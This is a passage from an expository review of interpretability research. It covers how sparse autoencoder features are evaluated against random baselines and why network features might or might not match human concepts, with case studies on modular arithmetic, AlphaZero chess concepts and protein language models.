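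$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the matched features fire for an added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for a removed one. If the "spotted" features always switched on and the "solid" features always switched off, the score would be $1-(-1)=2$. For the scenes, where objects only disappear, the maximum is 1.

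Klotz and colleagues then computed these and three existing scores for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and purely random activations. They reported this comparison for CLIP:

| Score | What it measures | Does it separate trained SAEs from untrained ones? |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Match between features and annotated concepts | Yes, on both datasets |
| TAPAScore | Response to a change in one concept | Yes, on both datasets; close to zero for the untrained SAE |
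| FMS | How well features predict attributes, with a trained predictor | On the scenes but not on the birds |
| Monosemanticity Score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Hardly, on either dataset |
| CKNNA | Whether images that were similar before the SAE remain similar after it | No; the untrained SAE scored higher |

The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the Monosemanticity Score and FMS, because Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole SAEs and they were designed for individual features. Still, the result matters to researchers who use such an average as evidence that an SAE has learned concepts, since an SAE with random weights can score about as well.

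An untrained SAE gets a higher MATCHScore as its dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score to correct for this. Even with this correction, larger trained dictionaries sometimes matched the annotations better while responding less reliably to changes in the images. On the bird images, the TopK SAE's match improved up to 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

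Both new measures, MATCHScore and TAPAScore, passed a fairly easy test, because the untrained SAE had random weights throughout. The soft-frozen baseline that did so well on Gemma had a trained encoder, and it is unknown whether the two measures would separate that baseline from a fully trained SAE. The study also did not include an untrained version of CLIP, so it cannot show how much of the match depends on what CLIP has learned.

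The scores also measure whether the SAE has features for a given list of human concepts, so a high MATCHScore would be possible even if most of the dictionary matched nothing on the list. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched features may respond to low-level or background properties and still play an important role in the model. The annotations can't confirm this because, as in Network Dissection, they don't cover every familiar concept.

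### Features that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained from different random seeds often find different features, although they should find the same ones if those are features the model really has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and several SAE designs, and TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

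To see which features reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near this average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

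Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features separately from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 then predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions much more.

The word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones. Stable features also had higher automated interpretation scores. So the features that contribute most to GPT-2's predictions tended to be more interpretable, which is modest evidence that the useful part of this dictionary is easier to understand than the rest. This evidence comes from one layer of a small, old model and relies on automated scores.

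An unstable feature may still reflect something real in the model. Suppose a model uses a four-dimensional region of its activation space. One SAE might describe it with four directions at right angles, and another with four directions that each mix the first four in equal amounts. No direction in one set would have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none would count as reappearing, yet both sets describe the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region in every SAE. The region may therefore be a property of the model, even though the individual directions depend on the seed.

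Some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction stops improving long before SAEs with different seeds begin to agree. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. If a trained SAE's directions are still changing when researchers stop training it, its lead over a nearly frozen baseline might also grow with more training, though nobody has shown this.

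Researchers can also increase agreement between SAEs by changing the training method, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a way to do this for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also reports that the archetypal SAE, another design, had seemed more stable only because its supposedly independent runs shared a starting point. Agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the language model has learned anything either. Every SAE could find the same feature for "papers" in an untrained transformer, because the word has the same embedding every time it appears.

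### Evidence that would support the stronger claims

The baselines do not cast doubt on the best individual examples. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the bridge's name in several scripts and on pictures of the bridge. In an untrained network, the Chinese and Greek names would have unrelated random embeddings, and nothing would make their representations similar. A feature that responds to both therefore depends on something the model has learned. The same reasoning applies to any feature whose description predicts when it fires across many different tokens, provided that researchers run the same search on an untrained model and find nothing similar.

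To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the output. TAPAScore, which Klotz and colleagues present as a causal test, instead changes the image and checks whether the feature's activation changes, so a feature that CLIP computes but does not use could score well. Changing a feature is also weak evidence without a comparison, since changing random directions can sometimes alter the output too. Liu and Deng's ablations are more convincing because they compare each feature with others of similar strength. A frozen decoder would provide another comparison.

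The claim that people can interpret most of what a model uses is harder to test. The average interpretability score of randomly chosen features cannot establish this claim, because it does not reflect how much each feature matters or what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues proposed a test that would account for both by replacing the real activations with ones predicted from the features' descriptions.

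## Why useful features might match human concepts

Researchers can examine only a small part of what a large network computes, so they rely on general arguments about the rest. A popular argument is that networks must have learned human concepts such as "wheel" and "noun", because people use these concepts to sort pictures and write sentences, and networks can now do these tasks too. Freiesleben finds this reasoning throughout machine learning but doubts that the conclusion follows, because a task usually has several solutions. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use the shapes that define them, cues that people also use (pleats and shoelaces), cues that people don't use (a typical texture), or accidents of the dataset such as background colour. All four can lower the training loss. Expecting networks to prefer human concepts therefore requires a further premise, and the main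 arguments differ in which one they use.

### A limited set of good summaries

The natural abstraction hypothesis adds a premise about the world. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, lists John Wentworth first among the people working on it and estimates the whole effort at one to ten full-time researchers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most details of a physical system have no predictable effect far away from it, because noise and chaos wipe them out. Only a short summary survives.
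2. A learner that has to predict distant effects needs this summary and gains little from the other details.
3. People and neural networks learn about the same world and have to predict many of the same things.
4. They will therefore learn roughly the same summaries, and these are the concepts people already use.

Gas in a box illustrates the first two steps. Every collision between molecules magnifies any error in their estimated positions, so forecasts of each molecule's position soon become worthless. The number of molecules, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, and physicists use these quantities to describe the gas.

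One way to make the idea precise is to look for information that many parts of a system share. Suppose that $n$ sensors measure the speed of a rotating gear at different places, and that sensor $i$ gives a reading $X_i$ equal to the true speed plus an independent error. The readings resemble each other only because the gear has a single speed. For anyone who already knows the speed, one reading contains no further information about the others. The proposed abstraction is the smallest variable $\Lambda$ with this property:

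$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

This definition depends on how someone divides the system into variables. Take two equally accurate sensors, and record their average $A = (X_1+X_2)/2$ and their difference $D = X_1 - X_2$ instead of the two readings. The covariance of the new variables is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X_1) - \mathrm{Var}(X_2)\big) = 0$$

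If the speed and the errors follow normal distributions, $A$ and $D$ are independent. They share no information, so there is now no abstraction under the definition, although $A$ is still a good estimate of the gear's speed. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that space supplies the right variables, because each small region affects its neighbours first. This reply is reasonable for gears but less helpful for a language model, whose inputs are tokens that a tokenizer has cut out of text.

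A more serious problem is that the hypothesis concerns what a learner ends up representing, while a network also needs features for detecting those things. In the invented example of two kinds of animal, a faint pattern of light and dark was spread over 10,000 pixels. The pattern is redundant, since any half of the pixels is enough to identify the animal 92% of the time. The kind of animal is the variable that makes the pixels independent of each other, and it is a human concept. But the network detects it by adding up thousands of pixels, with plus and minus signs that nobody could remember. A network can therefore learn a natural abstraction using features that match no human concept.

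The third premise is also weaker for some concepts than for others. The concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" probably also depends on human instincts and history, and a learner that lacks these may divide up the subject differently. When a full summary is too long to remember, a learner's goals determine what it leaves out. A large network may also keep details that would overwhelm a person. The hypothesis is most convincing for physical objects and quantities that affect many other things.

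### Agreement between models

If learning about the same world produces the same summaries of it, separately trained networks should resemble each other. According to the universality hypothesis, they do, at least when their tasks and data are similar. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Shallow Review credits to Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, the representations of models in general should approach a shared model of reality as the models improve. By this argument, the models' features should match human concepts because people learn from the same reality and should therefore share the representations.

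The evidence that different models learn the same features and mechanisms is mixed. Curve detectors recur in many vision models. Language models of different sizes develop induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that what came after it will come next again. But networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations in a different order, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. Networks seem to share general strategies more reliably than particular features.

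Even if all models learned the same features, it would not follow that people have matching concepts, because models have things in common that people lack. For example, two language models with the same tokenizer can both benefit from a feature for a base64 digit that the tokenizer left as a separate token, but no human reader needs that feature. Image models provide a direct counterexample, because networks with different architectures learn the same non-robust features from pictures, and people don't see those features.

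The usual measures of agreement can miss such differences. Many of them check which inputs a model places close together. Rotating the activation space leaves every distance unchanged, but Bau and colleagues found that it can stop most of the concepts that single units detect from showing up in any single unit. The measures can also miss weak features. Suppose a model represents "animal or vehicle" as $+10$ or $-10$ and an unfamiliar texture as $+1$ or $-1$ along another direction. For two images that differ in both, the first feature contributes $20^2 = 400$ to the squared distance and the second only $2^2 = 4$. If people share only the first feature, their similarity judgements would still agree almost perfectly with the model's distances.

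Similarity judgements are still useful evidence about a model's broad organisation. Among the vision transformers that Colin and colleagues studied, those that grouped things more as people do also tended to have more interpretable features.

### Text written by people

Language models have a more direct reason to learn human concepts, which is that people wrote most of their training data. A writer's words depend on what the writer has in mind. A critic who disliked a film will choose different words from one who enjoyed it, long before stating a verdict, so a model that tracks the critic's opinion can predict the review better.

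A feature for a concept the writer is using can lower a language model's loss whenever the concept affects the next token in a way that the model's other features don't already capture. This applies to "justice" as well as "tree", because people use both concepts when they write, and a concept doesn't have to correspond to a distinct kind of physical thing to affect the text.

Any variable that helps to predict text is useful to a language model, whether or not it is a human concept. For example, people unintentionally differ in how often they write "of" or "upon". Few readers would notice this pattern, but it can help a model to identify the author and so predict the next word better. Usefulness for prediction is therefore a good reason to expect many human concepts in a language model, but not to expect only those. Each concept also need not have its own feature, since a model could spread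 one over many directions.

If features matched human concepts mainly because models learn from human text, models trained without text should have fewer such features. The image models described earlier don't clearly fit this prediction. DINOv2 learned some recognisable features without any text, and SigLIP's features were not easy to describe even though it learned from text.

Game-playing models are a cleaner case. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without chess books, and it represents some of the concepts that human players use. The structure of the game must have been enough. Such a match can be hard to find, as happened with a transformer trained on Othello moves. Researchers used a linear probe to try to read the board from its activations, but failed at first because they asked which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. A linear probe succeeded once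 they used the ordinary human concepts of "mine" and "theirs", asking which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

The argument from human text gives little reason to expect a match in models of proteins or DNA, because evolution produced those sequences, rather than people expressing ideas. Features can still match human concepts if biologists have already discovered the structure that makes a sequence predictable, but a model might also use structure that nobody has a concept for yet.

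### Recovering the variables behind the data

Identifiability theory studies when a learner must recover the hidden variables that produced its data. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use it to argue that networks trained to classify have an orderly internal structure. They imagine that the world first draws a list of hidden variables $z$, one of which might be whether an elephant is present. A process $g$ turns the list into an image $x = g(z)$, and a network $f$ turns the image into activations $y = f(x)$. Both steps are nonlinear, but under certain conditions the combination is linear:

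$$y = f(g(z)) = Az$$

for some fixed matrix $A$. The network has then recovered the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, so each activation is a weighted sum of them. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Random draws of the hidden variables really do generate the data.
- The activations preserve enough information to determine the hidden variables.
- Every hidden variable matters for the task.
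- Training reaches the best possible solution.

If there are more variables than activations, no linear map can preserve them all in general, because more than one list $z$ can produce the same $y$. Klindt and colleagues therefore also assume that only a few variables are active at a time. Methods such as sparse autoencoders can then, in principle, recover the separate variables.

Klindt and colleagues illustrate the linear structure with generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. A vision transformer's activations for the first two pictures add up to approximately its activations for the third. In ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the pixels gave no such improvement. This is evidence that some familiar concepts combine by addition. However, the researchers chose the concepts, and the test would give the same result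 if the network also had thousands of features that nobody recognised.

The theory does not require the hidden variables to be human concepts. Klindt and colleagues treat as optional the assumption that people could predict how changing one of the variables would affect the image. In the invented animal example, the hidden variables might be ear length $e$ and the strength of the faint pattern $p$. Both help to identify the animal. If the theory's assumptions held, identifiability would guarantee that the network recovers both, including the pattern strength, which nobody can see and which matches no human concept.

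Recovery up to a linear transformation also does not determine which features the network has. If $e$ is ear length and $p$ is another of the original variables, one activation could be $e + p$ and another $e - p$. Each activation mixes the two variables, although half the sum of the activations is exactly $e$. Without a further condition, such as sparsity, the mixtures describe the network as well as the original variables do.

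The true variables are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues propose using interpretability scores to check whether a method has found them. This check is sensible for someone who already believes that the true variables are interpretable. It cannot support that belief, because a method that correctly recovered an unfamiliar variable would receive a lower score for doing so.

Their review of earlier work includes a study by Murphy and colleagues, who built two sets of word vectors, one of them sparse, and tested how well people could interpret the individual dimensions. Precision on this test was 46% for the ordinary vectors and 92% for the sparse ones, yet the two sets were about equally good at predicting human behaviour and brain scans. Low interpretability can therefore result from the choice of dimensions rather than from the information in the vectors.

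### How training produces a direction for a concept

Identifiability theory describes the end of ideal training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how a direction for a concept develops along the way. They consider red and blue squares and circles. In a network's activations, the step from the average red circle to the average red square is one version of the shape direction, $\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}$, and the same step among blue objects is another, $\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}$. Their measure of abstraction is the cosine similarity of the two:

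$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}} \cdot \mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the network has a single direction for shape that works for both colours. What can prevent this is a competing distinction, which puts red squares and blue circles in one group and blue squares and red circles in the other. Few people would call either group a concept. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of this odd distinction in the inputs divided by the strength of the shape distinction, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio in the targets that the network learns to predict. For a simple linear network with two layers, the final value is

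$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If the targets don't depend on the odd distinction, $\nu_y = 0$ and the network ends with a perfectly consistent shape direction. If both ratios are 0.25, $\alpha_\infty$ is 0.6. If the odd distinction is twice as strong as shape in both the inputs and the targets, $\alpha_\infty$ is about $-0.33$. A rule for recognising squares learned from red objects would then tend to fail on blue ones.

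Deeper linear networks end with a higher $\alpha$ when the targets favour shape more consistently than the inputs do. If the shape distinction is strong enough overall, a network that starts with very small weights can come close to $\alpha = 1$ and stay there for a long time, even if its final $\alpha$ is lower. A clean direction for a concept may therefore be temporary. In ReLU networks, the final result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

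Parts of this theory hold in real networks. In small convolutional networks trained on coloured shapes, consistency rose with depth, and its peak was lower when the starting weights were larger, as the linear theory predicts. Yang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, certain nonlinear functions, including ReLU, cannot make a consistent direction more consistent and usually make it less so. They then tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, using 18 concepts such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. When they removed the nonlinear function from the MLP block just before the activations they measured, $\alpha$ rose for all 18.

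Researchers chose and labelled the concepts in all these tests, so we can't tell from the tests what else the networks learned. Under the formula, a human concept gets a consistent direction when it is prominent in the data and helps the network match its targets across contexts. The same would be true of a property that no human has named. For example, if "red square or blue circle" helped the network match its targets more than shape did, the network would represent that grouping more strongly than shape.

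### What people need concepts for

People use concepts for more than prediction. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) points out that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and that they face many different tasks. A concept such as "wheel" is useful for recognising cars, repairing bicycles and giving instructions to a mechanic. A network that only has to recognise cars may do better with a texture that is useless for anything else.

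This is a good reason to doubt that an image classifier needs human concepts. It applies less well to current language models, which learn from human communication and have to predict text about a huge range of activities, so they are under some of the pressures that Freiesleben and König find missing. However, a language model never has to communicate its internal features to anyone. It can write sentences that use human concepts but compute those sentences from features that have no names.

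An experiment with a simple game shows how people and networks can do the same task in different ways. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022), Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and small recurrent networks a seven-by-seven grid of covered tiles. The aim was to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a tree or a symmetrical pattern.

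For each rule, the researchers also made boards that had similar statistics but did not come from the rule. They trained a separate network to predict any one tile from all the others, then started with random boards and repeatedly redrew each tile according to the network's predictions. These boards had similar numbers of red tiles and similar patterns among neighbouring tiles to the boards made from the rule, with exceptions for two rules.

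People did better on the boards made by rules than on the statistical imitations, while the networks did the reverse. People also beat the networks on the rule-based boards overall and for seven of the eight rules. On the imitations, the networks' overall lead over people was not statistically significant ($p = 0.341$), although the paper's introduction describes it as significant. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people having learned to use the abstract rules and the networks having learned to use statistical patterns that accompany them.

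That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only performance, not the features inside the networks. The imitation boards also came from a neural network, so they may contain patterns that are especially easy for neural networks to learn. Each playing network trained on only one kind of board, whereas the people had a lifetime of experience with shapes. The result is therefore a reason not to infer shared concepts from good performance, but it provides little evidence about a large model trained on many tasks.

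### How many useful features lack a human concept

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He bases this partly on transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a trained network for a related task. This often works well with little new data, so the network's features cannot all be specific to its first dataset. Transfer learning's success doesn't show whether those features are human concepts, because a feature for sweater texture could also be useful for other tasks.

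For the human concepts, Freiesleben relies on a method called testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers collect images with and without a chosen concept and train a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for the two groups. The classifier gives them a direction that represents the concept, and they check whether moving the activations slightly in that direction changes the network's prediction. Researchers have used the method to show, for example, that a network used colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may actually represent "orange". The method also cannot discover a concept that people lack, because researchers have to supply examples of it. For non-human concepts, he relies on adversarial examples instead.

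He also speculates that, for prediction alone, useful concepts that people don't use probably outnumber those they do. A simple count supports this. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the classes are equally common, knowing which group an image belongs to removes exactly one bit of uncertainty about its class, whichever of these splits is used. Splitting the classes into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle removes slightly less, 0.97 bits. A category that people don't use, such as "cats, deer, frogs, ships and trucks", is therefore slightly more informative than "animals".

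But most of these groupings would be redundant in a network. Four well-chosen yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish ten classes, and another grouping would not help to tell them apart. Cats, deer, frogs, ships and trucks also have few visible properties in common, so a network would more or less have to recognise each class before it could compute that grouping. Animals share fur, legs and eyes, which makes their category easier to compute. A network with limited capacity should tend to learn the useful features that are easy to compute, and some of those will be human concepts because the things in a human category often look or behave alike.

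However, features that are easy for a network to detect are not always easy for a person to detect, as the faint pattern in the animal pictures shows. As networks grow and surpass people at more tasks, they may also become able to use features too complex for people to follow, though Colin and colleagues studied only six vision models, too few to settle this.

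## Features for which people have no concept yet

When nobody can describe a feature, there are three possible explanations. The method that isolated it may have divided the model's activations wrongly, leaving a fragment or a mixture of things that people would recognise. The feature may be a concept that people could learn but haven't yet. Or people may be unable to understand it at all. Only this third case would refute the claim that people could in principle understand every useful feature. The three cases look alike at first because the researcher sees only a list of inputs with no apparent pattern. Researchers have made more progress in distinguishing them in arithmetic, chess and protein biology, where people already know a good deal about what there is to learn.

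### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, $100 + 50 = 150$, which leaves 37. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got almost all of the others right.

Collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly would not help much with this model. One quantity it computes is highest when the remainder is 0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78 or 105. The gaps between these numbers alternate between 8 and 27, but the list doesn't suggest a concept.

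The model places numbers on a circle, much as a clock does when five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For each input $a$ and a frequency $k$, it computes

$$\cos(w_k a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Adding 1 to $a$ moves the point $k/113$ of the way round the circle. The model does the same for $b$ and then combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry. If the two angles are $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, one of these identities is

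$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

This adds the angles. The model scores each possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For $k=14$, eight steps come to 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The model adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which gives high scores to different wrong answers. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the one off by 8 would score 1.4. The puzzling list of remainders comes from the cosine for $k=42$.

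Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the model. A formula using a single frequency closely fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, and replacing those activations with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the MLP activations, and without them the model did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

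This is close to a test that Bricken and colleagues proposed for language models, which replaces the real activations with predicted ones. Here the description passes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a later study of similar networks, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". The features match human concepts (angles and rotation), but the researchers recognised them from the mathematics of the task rather than from lists of examples. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the work took a lot of manual effort for one small network with one task.

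### Multiplication in the wrong order

Small transformers also learn to multiply and take the remainder, but researchers found this harder to explain than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes exact analysis of operations other than addition as likely to be challenging, and proposes indirect measures of what the networks learned. Researchers looked for waves like those in the addition network and found a dense mixture of all frequencies instead of a few clear ones.

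According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture was an artefact of putting the numbers in the wrong order. Take remainders after division by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | $3^0$ | $3^1$ | $3^2$ | $3^3$ | $3^4$ | $3^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 6 equals $3^3$ and 4 equals $3^4$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives $3^7$. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so $3^7$ has the same remainder as $3^1$, which is 3. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since $6 \times 4 = 24$ leaves a remainder of 3. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition on a circle. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few clear frequencies appeared, and the neurons fell into groups by frequency.

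This is an example of dividing activations in the wrong place. Features that had looked uninterpretable turned out to match a concept that mathematicians already had, although the networks were no simpler than in 2024. Failing to find a concept that matches a feature is therefore weak evidence that people can't understand it. But the researchers could work out the right order from the known rules of multiplication, and nobody has an equally complete theory of English from which to work out the right coordinates for a language model.

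### Knowledge without a feature of its own

There may also be no separate feature to find. Much of the work on SAEs assumes both that whatever a network represents has its own direction in activation space and that people can understand each direction in isolation, though one could be true without the other. A strong version of this view implies that a long enough list of features would fully describe a model.

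The second assumption can fail even if the first is true. Suppose that a model repeats an internal step several times and uses one direction to count the repetitions. The direction has a single, simple function, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. Someone looking at the texts on which it was active could not work out its meaning without knowing which procedure it belonged to.

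The first assumption can fail too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, in which a system behaves as though it followed a rule that is stored nowhere. A chess program might have a feature for how knights move, or the rule might exist only in the combined effect of many small mechanisms. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a program that looks up an explicit rule still needs a way to apply it. A program that searches ahead may also give one move a higher value than another simply because of how thousands of possible continuations turned out, and it need not represent the reason anywhere.

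Present methods have trouble distinguishing a model with tacit knowledge from one whose features are explicit but unfamiliar, because in both cases researchers search for interpretable directions and don't find them. To show that the knowledge is tacit, they would need to identify a mechanism with a clear function and show that operations on directions describe it badly. The circle for the days of the week is a step towards this, since no single direction can represent it, but it is still an explicit representation that people easily recognise.

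Tacit knowledge limits what a list of features can explain. But people understand every feature that tacit knowledge involves, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that useful features are interpretable.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the trained network of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to people.

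They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a direction $v$ in the network's activations can represent. To find candidates, they used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero explores before each move. They took the line of play that it preferred and a worse one, and compared the network's activations at each step $t$, written $z_t^+$ for the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the other. They then solved

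$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The solution is a sparse direction along which the better line scores higher throughout. The search has to exclude $v=0$, which also meets these conditions. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality was reversed.

The researchers used two filters to shorten the list. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning that another AI agent more quickly learned to play the relevant positions after studying examples of the concept. The second kept only concepts containing information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each remaining concept, the researchers collected chess positions in which the best plan used it.

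In one of these positions, most players would use a rook to continue their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and starts to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, but they describe this one roughly as dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board.

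Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, but they describe the study as small and preliminary.

The result is encouraging, but it is unclear why the grandmasters improved. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or something more general about how AlphaZero plays, such as that it often regroups slowly instead of attacking. They may also have improved simply with practice. Since the researchers discarded concepts that the AI agent could not learn, the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn.

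It is also unclear how new the concepts are. According to Schut and colleagues, many of them combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that their analysis covered only standard chess. Some of what a chess network learns may depend on familiar positions, since another neural chess engine, rated 2750 in standard chess, drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

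By Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human when people can both use it and communicate about it. The grandmasters' better moves are evidence that they could use what they learned. Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of communication by teaching with examples, and they expect that other fields may need new language for what machines have learned. A new word would name a shared concept only if players who had learned it from different puzzles applied it to the same new positions, which nobody has tested.

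People can also learn from a program without examining its features. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human Go players improved after the program AlphaGo introduced unconventional strategies. This evidence comes from a much larger group, and it supports the idea that people can learn ideas from a superhuman program. However, the players learned from AlphaGo's moves, so they may not have formed the same concepts as the program.

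### Protein features that match no label

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. One such model, ESM-2, is given chains with about 15% of the amino acids hidden and learns to predict them from the rest. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that ESM-2 trains only on sequences, yet its representations contain information about which parts of the folded protein touch.

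To look for matches with human concepts, researchers compare SAE features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have labelled parts of proteins. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested 476 of its concepts on about 31 million amino acids. A feature counted as a match if its $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5. The study compared two sizes of ESM-2 and two types of SAE, each with 20,480 features:

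| Model size and SAE type | Concepts found | Matching pairs of feature and concept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million parameters, Matryoshka | 72 (15.1%) | 287 |
| 8 million parameters, TopK | 95 (20.0%) | 844 |
| 3 billion parameters, Matryoshka | 233 (48.9%) | 2,677 |
| 3 billion parameters, TopK | 233 (48.9%) | 2,461 |

The larger model represents many more of the concepts that biologists use, so in this case the more capable model was the closer match. But 48.9% is the share of concepts that have a matching feature. The share of features that match a concept is at most 13% (2,677 of 20,480), which assumes that every pair in the best case involves a different feature.

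Some of the other 87% may still represent known biology. *InterPLM* (2024), which compared features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, found that many features were much more specific than the labels. A feature that covers one small part of a labelled region can be easy to understand and still score badly. InterPLM also found a group of related features that matched no Swiss-Prot concept, but the researchers could tell that they responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists already knew about these enzymes, but the comparison had no matching label.

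In the same study's control experiment, no feature from models with random weights matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches with biological concepts depend on training. Hundreds of features in the random models did respond to individual types of amino acid, much like the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in untrained language models.

Another way to deal with unmatched features is to have a language model describe them. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE for a newer protein model, ESMC, and has GPT-5 describe all 16,384 of the SAE's features. GPT-5 assigned 2,984 of them to binding sites, 3,096 to structural motifs and 1,189 to catalytic function, for example. These descriptions may cover things that Swiss-Prot doesn't. But because this method gives every feature a biological description, it can't show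 which features have no known biological meaning unless someone also tests how well each description predicts the feature's activity.

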